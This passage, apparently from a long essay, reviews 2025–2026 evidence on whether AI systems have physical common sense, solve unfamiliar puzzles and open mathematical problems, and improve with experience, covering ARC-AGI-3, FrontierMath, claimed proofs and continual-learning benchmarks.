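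Results on paired questions also cast doubt on whether changing the prompt helps. One instruction raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on an earlier set of trap questions but did not improve its selectivity on the pairs. Li and colleagues planned 12 comparisons between prompts in advance, and only one showed an improvement. Wu and colleagues' instruction to check feasibility might work better, but researchers would need to test it on possible tasks as well as impossible ones.

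A right answer is even harder to interpret when the question is famous. In the poll of six models, Sonar Pro's answer cited the published car-wash test and named the models that had passed it. Claude Opus 4.6's answer called the distance "a red herring designed to make you think walking is the sensible choice". GPT-6 Astra's knowledge extends to the end of April 2026, over two months after the question went viral, so the question and its answer may well be in its training data. A correct answer from Astra would therefore be weak evidence of common sense, and a wrong one would be surprising. The gift-card version, or an obstacle that nobody has written about, would be a fairer test.

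### Seeing and handling things

All the tests so far use words, and LeCun would expect gaps in the knowledge of any system that learned mainly from text. Researchers can use video to test physical common sense without language. Psychologists show infants a ball rolling behind a screen, then remove the screen to show that the ball has vanished. Babies tend to look longer at such impossible events than at ordinary ones. Researchers can similarly check whether a network that predicts video makes larger prediction errors on the impossible film than on a matching possible one.

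In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of the system that later controlled robot arms, could distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones about 98 per cent of the time on a test called IntPhys. It had learned only from ordinary videos, and versions trained on one week of video still did better than chance. A network that predicted individual pixels did little better than guessing, which supports LeCun's view that a system should predict summaries of what it sees rather than every pixel.

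IntPhys used simple computer-generated scenes, but later that year Florian Bordes and colleagues, also at Meta, released a successor with more varied and realistic ones. On the new test, people were nearly always right, while most of the models scored close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. V-JEPA's success carried over poorly to these more complicated scenes.

Video generators can produce convincing pictures that get the physics wrong. Saman Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed real events, such as objects colliding or liquids pouring, and had several generators continue each film from its opening. The continuations often broke physical laws, and the generators with the most realistic pictures were not the most physically accurate. These results are from 2025, and video systems have changed quickly since.

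Household robots have to combine common sense with action. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, held in late 2025, set 50 chores in simulated homes, and the winning entry scored 26 per cent, with partial credit for unfinished chores. A robot can lose points by dropping a cup even if it has correctly identified where the cup belongs, so a low score can reflect poor common sense, clumsiness or both.

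## Can systems solve unfamiliar problems and find new knowledge?

Household robots fail at some chores that people already know how to do. If machines could only return what people gave them, they should do worst on unfamiliar kinds of puzzles and on questions that nobody has answered.

### Puzzles with an unstated rule

Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In this invented example, dots are empty cells, # is grey, and R, G and B are red, green and blue.

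```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test
Before    R . . .       . . . G       . . . .
          . # # .       # # . .       # . . .
          . # # .       # # . .       # # . B

After     . . . .       . . . .
          . R R .       G G . .          ?
          . R R .       G G . .
```

The grey cells turn red in the first example but green in the second, so the rule can't simply be that grey turns red. A rule that fits both is that the grey shape takes the colour of the loose cell, which then disappears. The answer to the test is therefore a blue L-shape where the grey one was, and nothing else. A solver that had learned to paint two-by-two squares would get it wrong. The puzzle requires only notions such as object and colour, not language or facts.

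The second version, from 2025, combines several such rules in one puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, recorded top scores of about 3 per cent in May 2025 and 92.5 per cent in July 2026. Entrants to its 2025 competition had limited computing power and did much worse, with the winner scoring 24 per cent according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

ARC Prize doesn't publish the test puzzles, so a model is unlikely to have stored their answers. But the format is well known, and developers can train models on any number of similar puzzles. A model trained this way might still do badly on tasks in an unfamiliar format.

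### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the third version replaced the puzzles with games. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player gets grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells, a count of completed levels, and a list of available actions, such as pressing a direction key, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or what completes a level.

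The player has to experiment. Pressing a key may move one block and leave the others still, which suggests that the player controls that block. If the block then stops at a grey line, the line may be a wall. Later levels keep the rules the player has found and add new ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra's progress through a maze-like game with guards. Astra wrote a program to navigate, then one for the rules of combat and one to predict where the patrols would go, and it compared its predictions with what happened. In that trial Astra could run its own programs, which the human players could not do.

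The score rewards finishing levels and learning from few actions. According to *VISTA* (2026), a player who completes a level in as many actions as the human baseline gets full credit. Taking more actions earns partial credit, taking fewer can earn up to 115 per cent, and not finishing earns nothing. ARC Prize set the baseline by having about 500 members of the public play and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

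The best score at the launch in March was 0.5 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software around a model during a test) and 99.9 per cent with a different harness.

### Why one model has two scores

The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. With the standard one, Astra keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the context. The table shows Astra's scores at some of the reasoning settings ARC Prize tried.

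| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 per cent for Astra against 7.8 per cent for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, used scores from different harnesses. In July OpenAI had reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores.

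Neither harness contains the rules of any game, so the gap between their scores is evidence about memory, and both scores are evidence against the retrieval claim. People remember their own reasoning between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to how they played. ARC Prize still prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models. A person who had to rely on notes would quickly learn to write better ones, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness.

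With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even if machines learned to finish the games. But the score counts only practice within a game, which is *E* in Chollet's formula. It leaves out *P*, the relevant knowledge Astra brought from training. That training may have included similar games, since ARC Prize published 25 of them and anyone can build imitations.

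ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. At the launch, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and closed, each has a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Players who work out the rules can rely on them, which is rarely possible in an office or a laboratory.

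### Hard problems with known answers

Every ARC-AGI game has a designer who knows how to win it. Similarly, the people who wrote FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, know the answers. The problems in its top tier, Tier 4, are meant to be hard even for professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 in one run, or 13 per cent, and eight over two runs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

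OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 earlier problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. A middling score could therefore come mostly from problems OpenAI had seen. This is less of a concern with Astra's score of 98 per cent on 43 problems, because Astra missed only one and so must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too.

### Problems nobody had solved

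If a problem is truly unsolved, a model cannot solve it by retrieving a known answer. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) recounts that the model had found answers that were already online. Some later claims also involved problems that already had answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) mentions an Erdős problem that GPT-5.2 Pro appeared to solve in January 2026, but which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team-selection test.

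By May there was a much stronger case, also described by Liu. It concerned how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs, and a grid of *n* points has just under 2*n*. Erdős knew that other arrangements did better, but conjectured that the count could grow only slightly faster than *n*. For any fixed *δ* above 0, he thought it would stay below *n*^(1+*δ*) once *n* was large enough. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that seems to have little to do with points on a flat surface. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and wrote an explanation, and many thought the method new enough for a leading journal.

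The model had learned its tools from people, but no person had combined them in this way. Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" would describe this only if it were broadened to include finding a relevant theory in a distant field and applying it successfully.

Famous successes don't show how often models fail. Epoch therefore asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, to choose a fixed set. He picked 68 of the 652 that were open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). For each problem, a solution by a person had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

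According to the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet connection but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Epoch's software also confirms that the model has proved the intended statement without extra assumptions.

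GPT-6 Astra, a model available to customers, solved two of the 68 problems (3 per cent) on a modest budget. By 29 October, within two months of the test's launch, people and machines had solved a total of 17, or a quarter. Many of those solutions came in a single release from OpenAI, which used a stronger, unpublished model and did not follow Epoch's rules.

A proof in Lean settles a question only if the question was translated correctly into Lean. Suppose someone wants to state that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor but leaves out "above 1". A program can then correctly disprove the statement using the number 1, without showing anything about the intended claim. Such mistakes are common. Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*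 (2026), that library held 3,604 statements in October and had accepted 511 corrections to mistranslated ones. The paper's team translated 50 published theorems by hand and reviewed the translations, and AI checks then found mistakes in 11.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If each family answers one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only results it thought significant, or lower, if more of those results prove wrong. Andrew Sutherland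 of MIT has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Checking the rest depends on people having time to read the written arguments. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

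Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements and citations. Liu reports that an AI checker found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI manuscripts it examined, though their main conclusions survived. Liu helped to build the checker, so an independent trial would be stronger evidence.

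A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it comes with. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Liu notes that the proof is for a fluid acted on by an outside force, and does not settle the unforced Millennium Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found different arguments in the Lean code and the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does prove the result. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two proofs.

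A result can be correct without containing a new idea. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families to separate new methods from established tools and new combinations of those tools, and describes the verdicts on novelty as provisional and sometimes mixed. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model, rather than people, generated some of the questions, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

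### A proof that nobody yet understands

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

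The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posed about any such claim: whether the formal statement matches the real problem, whether the code runs, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general version.

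Checkers can therefore be far more confident that the theorem is true than anyone can be about why it is true. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, a written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. The result is new knowledge if a proof is a means of knowing that something is true, but mathematicians still have most of the work ahead of them if a proof is a means of understanding.

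The claimed proof was a joint effort by Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* begins with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end. Retrieving existing knowledge can't explain those steps, but the case is no evidence that Claude would have found the proof without an expert to choose the approach.

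### Who supplied the idea?

Alpöge has said what he contributed. In other cases the people involved disagree, and outsiders have little to go on.

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

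Even if both statements are true, they don't settle the main question. The group's findings might have contained the discovery itself or only its background. They might have been in the context when Claude did the work, or in the weights through later training, or they might have played no part because Claude was working from other evidence. An investigator would need the conversations, the training data and the dates to tell which of these happened, and only the company holds most of them. If the findings were only in the context, a good test would be to run the same model on the same question without them, but nobody could easily remove them from the weights.

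Mathematics has had similar disputes. Liu writes that after OpenAI published ten results in August, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on the Navier–Stokes problem when OpenAI announced its proof, and they alleged that the company had drawn on their data and ideas. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American (2026), "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models".

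People can help a system solve a problem without giving it any part of the proof. According to OpenAI's account in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the company spent millions of dollars running its model on the Millennium Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Knowing that a problem can be solved helps a researcher decide where to focus effort, and human mathematicians benefit from it too.

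People also contribute by choosing among a system's attempts. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed ten small problems from their own current research in a challenge called First Proof. Expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts by hand.

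### Research that no program can mark

Much of this success in mathematics depended on a checker, either Lean or a reader who could follow the argument, and most research has no check so definite. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves. The original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

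Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the judges were not neutral, since each had already answered the question in their own way. Both models also predate GPT-6 Astra. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model able to do the technical work can do research. The agents could build and run what an experiment required, but they did not produce a result the judges would accept, and no test software could have detected this failure during the work.

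### Models that have read only old books

Researchers can know what people have put into a system by controlling its training data. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on knowledge only up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system could check its theory against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known since 1859 did not quite fit Newton's laws.

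Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford took a step towards such a test in 2026 with talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931. They gave it a few programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, and asked it to write others. It did far worse than a similar model trained on modern text, and most of its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. But some of the changes made sense. When it was shown a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by replacing an addition with a subtraction. This is in-context learning of something its training text could not have contained, though the task is far simpler than discovering relativity.

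Passing Hassabis's test would be strong evidence if the training text stopped in 1911. Later text is difficult to remove because scans of old books can include introductions and footnotes added afterwards. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The examiners can also leak the answer because they know it. Their choice of question may point towards it, and if they run thousands of attempts, they can pick out the correct one.

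A failure would be harder to interpret, because few physicists of 1911 would have passed the test either. A model of this kind might also fail because too little old text survives. The builders of talkie had 260 billion tokens to train on, under 3 per cent of what GPT-5.5 had.

Epoch's Erdős problems avoid both the examiners' hindsight and the shortage of text. As of 29 October, every model Epoch had tested with a published knowledge cutoff had a cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. Nobody could have hinted at an answer, and the models were trained on modern text. Astra's two solutions are therefore discoveries in Hassabis's sense, though on a much smaller scale than general relativity and in a subject where a program can confirm them.

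## Do systems improve with experience after training?

Solving two of the Erdős problems did not change GPT-6 Astra's weights. If someone gave it the same problems a day later, it would have to start over unless its earlier proofs were in its context.

A model can store a lesson in its context, which here includes notes in a file, or in its weights. A lesson in the context works at once, and people can read, correct or delete it, but it takes up space and the model has to recognize when it applies. A lesson in the weights takes up no space in the context and is available in every conversation. However, people can't easily read or remove it, and adding it may damage other abilities.

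### Why new training can erase old abilities

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add 1 to other numbers, and then to add 2. As it learned to add 2, it quickly forgot how to add 1. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose the lost-property office uses a very simple network to predict how long an owner will take to collect an umbrella:

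days = *a* + *b* × *t*

Here *t* is 1 if the owner lost the umbrella on the airport train and 0 otherwise. With both weights at 5, the network correctly predicts 10 days for the airport train. Engineers then train it further on umbrellas from local trains, whose owners come after one day. Because *t* is 0 in all the new examples, training lowers *a* to 1 and leaves *b* at 5. The network is now right about local trains, but it predicts 6 days for the airport train, although those owners still come after 10. Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 9 would fit both groups, but training will reach those weights only if the examples include both groups.

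An obvious remedy is to mix the old examples with the new ones, but this takes more storage and computation as the data accumulate. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, describes this problem at Bosch, where machines produce too much sensor data for the company to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. The company's maintenance records covered 25 product configurations over five years, and a prediction model had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in production. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

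So machines can already learn continually in a narrow job. Bosch's engineers also knew exactly which earlier abilities they had to protect. A language model has far more abilities to lose, and nobody has a complete list of them to check after each update.

### A test with and without memory

Most products avoid this risk by leaving the weights unchanged and relying on the context. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much systems learn this way. It used six long tasks, each a series of related problems, and specialists confirmed that experience with the early problems should help with the later ones.

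| Task | Length | What experience can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about an unfamiliar database | 40 questions | What the obscure column names mean |
| Fix bugs in two software projects | 19 bugs | Where the important code is and how to test it |
| Map radio transmitters | 90 scans | Which channels exist but sometimes fall silent |
| Play poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent |
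| Forecast furniture sales | 12 years | How fast sales of each group of products grow |
| Estimate survival from an invented disease | 20 reports | How five differently designed studies fit together |

In the database, for example, a column named "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system may run up to 15 trial queries before answering each question, and it gets a higher score for using fewer. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes false.

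A strong model might do well at all this without learning anything along the way. The researchers therefore ran each system both with its memory of earlier problems and without it, and calculated:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose a system with no memory needs six trial queries per question. Its score is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. If memory reduces the number to three, the score rises to 0.8, and the gain is 0.2/0.4, or 50 per cent. A weaker system that rose from 0.2 to 0.4 would also improve by 0.2, but its gain would be only 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent, because it had more room for improvement.

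The best of the 12 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier problems in its context, gained 25.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7, a more powerful model, gained 19.5 per cent with the same setup.

These figures make the systems look worse than they are, because no learner could reach 100 per cent. To get the maximum score on the database, a system must answer every question correctly without a trial query, including the first question, when it can't yet know what the columns are called. To get the maximum for fixing bugs, it must solve each one in a single step. A human score would be a better standard of comparison, but none exists yet. Snorkel AI, a company that helped to build the test, is working on human comparisons for some of the tasks.

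The best system clearly improved at forecasting sales and mapping transmitters, but it scored about the same with or without memory in poker, bug fixing and the disease studies. One of the poker opponents calls every bet and never bluffs. A reasonably attentive person would probably notice this within 20 hands and start betting more on good cards.

### Do memory systems help?

Some of the systems used software to decide what to remember. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and later retrieves the ten that seem most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook and revises it after each problem. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes. Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed the same 12 systems in late November, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Its figures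 differ from those in the paper. The table compares the five systems that used GPT-5.4.

| Form of memory | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in the context beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it in the paper and scored slightly higher on the leaderboard. The margins of error are also wide, at about nine points either way for the full history and six for Mem0. It is safer to conclude that an elaborate memory system may add nothing and can cost three times as much.

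A summary can lose details that matter later, and it can preserve mistakes. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often formed a wrong belief early on and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. They also divided each system's gain into what it carried over when conditions changed and what it learned while conditions stayed the same. GPT-5.4 with the full history carried over almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but was slower to adapt to new conditions. Notes may therefore suit jobs in which earlier situations recur, even if a full history gives better results overall.

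The longest task had only 120 problems, which an office worker might handle in a week, so the results may not hold for longer jobs. The tests included no methods that change the model's weights.

Another test, CL-bench from Tencent and Fudan University, has almost the same name. Epoch AI describes it as a test of whether a model can absorb new material from its context, such as the rules of an invented legal system, and reason with it. The model is given the material in writing and doesn't have to discover it over a series of attempts, so a high score would show good in-context learning, but not improvement with practice.

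A system's score can also rise while it works on a single task. For *EdgeBench* (2026), a team at ByteDance gave five models 12 hours of interaction with each of 134 tasks. Average performance after *t* hours closely followed the formula

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*)

where *S*max is the level the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *β* controls the curve's shape. For Claude Opus 4.8 these were 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93, which gives about 30 per cent after one hour and 51 per cent after 12. This is real progress during a day's work. But more hours also allow more attempts, so such a curve can rise even if the model learns nothing that would help with the next task.

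### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI built a test in which a model can repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The opening part has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model gets the rulebook, may keep notes, and is told that only the last few playthroughs count.

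Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that none of the three models tested, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved over 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level.

The models' main weakness was handling fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from a player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. Experts take about 0.6 fatigue per round, while random play results in about 3.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each averaged 2.1, and practice didn't lower it. The models also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst and they could use most of their playthroughs to experiment.

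Epoch AI then gave the models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. With the guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they were poor at using lessons as well as finding them. Models can similarly know that water runs through a slotted spoon and still plan to carry water in one. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

By October some models were learning. Epoch AI now compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it has only two and must score as highly as it can straight away, counting the better of the last two playthroughs in each case. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models two or three more. In July these differences had been about zero or negative. Epoch AI also says that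 stronger models take better notes.

A gain of five objectives out of 21 is substantial, but it came in "one experimental setting", and scores on this test depend heavily on the settings. When Epoch AI had the harness condense the conversation sooner, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as most models gained from practice. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. Epoch AI also dropped a version with 18 playthroughs because the additional ones made little difference, whereas people may need dozens to master the game.

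### People, a powerful card and an audit

At first Epoch AI had only one human score for comparison, 20 out of 21, from an experienced player. So in July and August it recruited 15 people from the test designers' personal and professional contacts. It paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and gave them up to ten playthroughs under conditions close to the models'. Two dropped out early, and the best of the remaining 13 achieved all 21 objectives. According to Epoch AI, leading models have scored above the median person on average since the release of GPT-6 Astra.

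This comparison of final scores doesn't measure learning. Some of the people already knew the game, and a model that starts well can beat a person who improves more. Epoch AI also measured how much people improved between their first two playthroughs and their last two. But the players knew that the first two wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard at the start, although none of them seemed to play those games carelessly.

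Astra's highest scores depended on a single card. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the test's designers, Astra used the card to get a perfect score in over half its attempts. The card lets a player avoid much of the difficulty caused by fatigue and travel in the game. Earlier models had played it but did not take full advantage of it, while the best human player also relied on it. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure all-round learning rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick".

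The ban makes sense for that purpose, but it removes evidence relevant to the retrieval claim, because finding a powerful strategy in an obscure game is hard to explain as recall of what people wrote about it. The discovery may not show learning from experience, though, since Astra could have identified the card's potential from the rules, without practice. The ban also makes the comparison with people less even, because they played when the card was still legal.

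In July, Generality Labs, an outside firm paid by Epoch AI, audited the test. It praised the game but thought that the test "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up kept models from showing all they could do. The auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. They suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before the harness condensed the conversation.

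Epoch AI declined to tell models to manage their notes, because it wants to know whether they do it well without being told. It accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn. An employer might reasonably care more about that maximum, since it is easy to tell a model to tidy its notes every evening, but a model that needs the reminder is further from learning on its own.

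### A model that writes its own training material

All the learning so far took place in the context. Researchers have also tried to let models make lasting changes to their weights, and one problem is that the raw form of a lesson may be a poor form to train on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare a model to a student who learns more from rewriting lecture notes than from rereading the textbook. Their method, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop:

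1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. Software fine-tunes the model on those statements.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop is reinforcement learning. The model writes several lists, the software tries each one, and training makes the model more likely to write lists like the most successful ones. This rewards the model for producing good training material, so it learns to write better material for itself.

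After fine-tuning on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Once the outer loop was complete, fine-tuning with the model's own statements raised this to 47.0 per cent. Statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, were slightly less effective.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on grid puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. The model chose how to make extra training examples by turning or flipping the given ones, and chose settings such as how fast to change the weights. After the outer loop, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20 per cent before it and none when the model just had the examples in its context. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because this small model could solve them with suitable training. The best settings that people had found still did better.

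With SEAL, the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it learned new ones. The model also had limited control over its own learning. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model chooses the training data and some settings, but the procedure that updates the weights is fixed. People also picked the passages and wrote the questions that determined the rewards.

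### Turning a lesson in the context into a lesson in the weights

In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, forgetting was the main target. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate answers that someone else wrote, perhaps in a style far from its own, and this can change many weights that have nothing to do with the new skill. The researchers had the model learn from itself instead, in two roles. The teacher is the model with an expert's example in its context, and the student is the same model without it. Training goes as follows:

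1. The student answers a question in its own words.
2. The teacher, which can see the expert's example, assigns its own probabilities to the words the student used and to the alternatives.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The basic formula is

loss = average of ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

over the answers the student gives. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53, and it reaches 0 when the student agrees with the teacher. In practice the researchers got the best results from a variant that averages over the teacher's probabilities.

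The method requires a teacher that is better than the student but not very different from it. On a task of choosing the right software tool, the model was correct 42 per cent of the time alone and 100 per cent of the time with an expert's example. Each example answered the same question the model was asked, which makes the second figure less impressive. More importantly, the teacher stayed much closer to the original model than a model did after ordinary fine-tuning. By the same kind of measure as the loss above, its distance from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

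The researchers then taught one model three skills in turn: answering science questions, using tools and reasoning about medical cases. With self-distillation it learned each skill and kept the others. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped when training on the next one began.

This is good evidence against the idea that a language model must forget whenever its weights change, though it covers only three skills, far fewer than a person learns over a career. The method also needs expert examples, and it won't work for a model that can't make use of an example in its context. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a related method learned a new set of programming problems with a better balance between gaining new abilities and forgetting old ones than ordinary trial and error. Fine-tuning the model on the teacher's answers caused more forgetting,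 which suggests that having the student practise on its own answers helps it retain what it knows.

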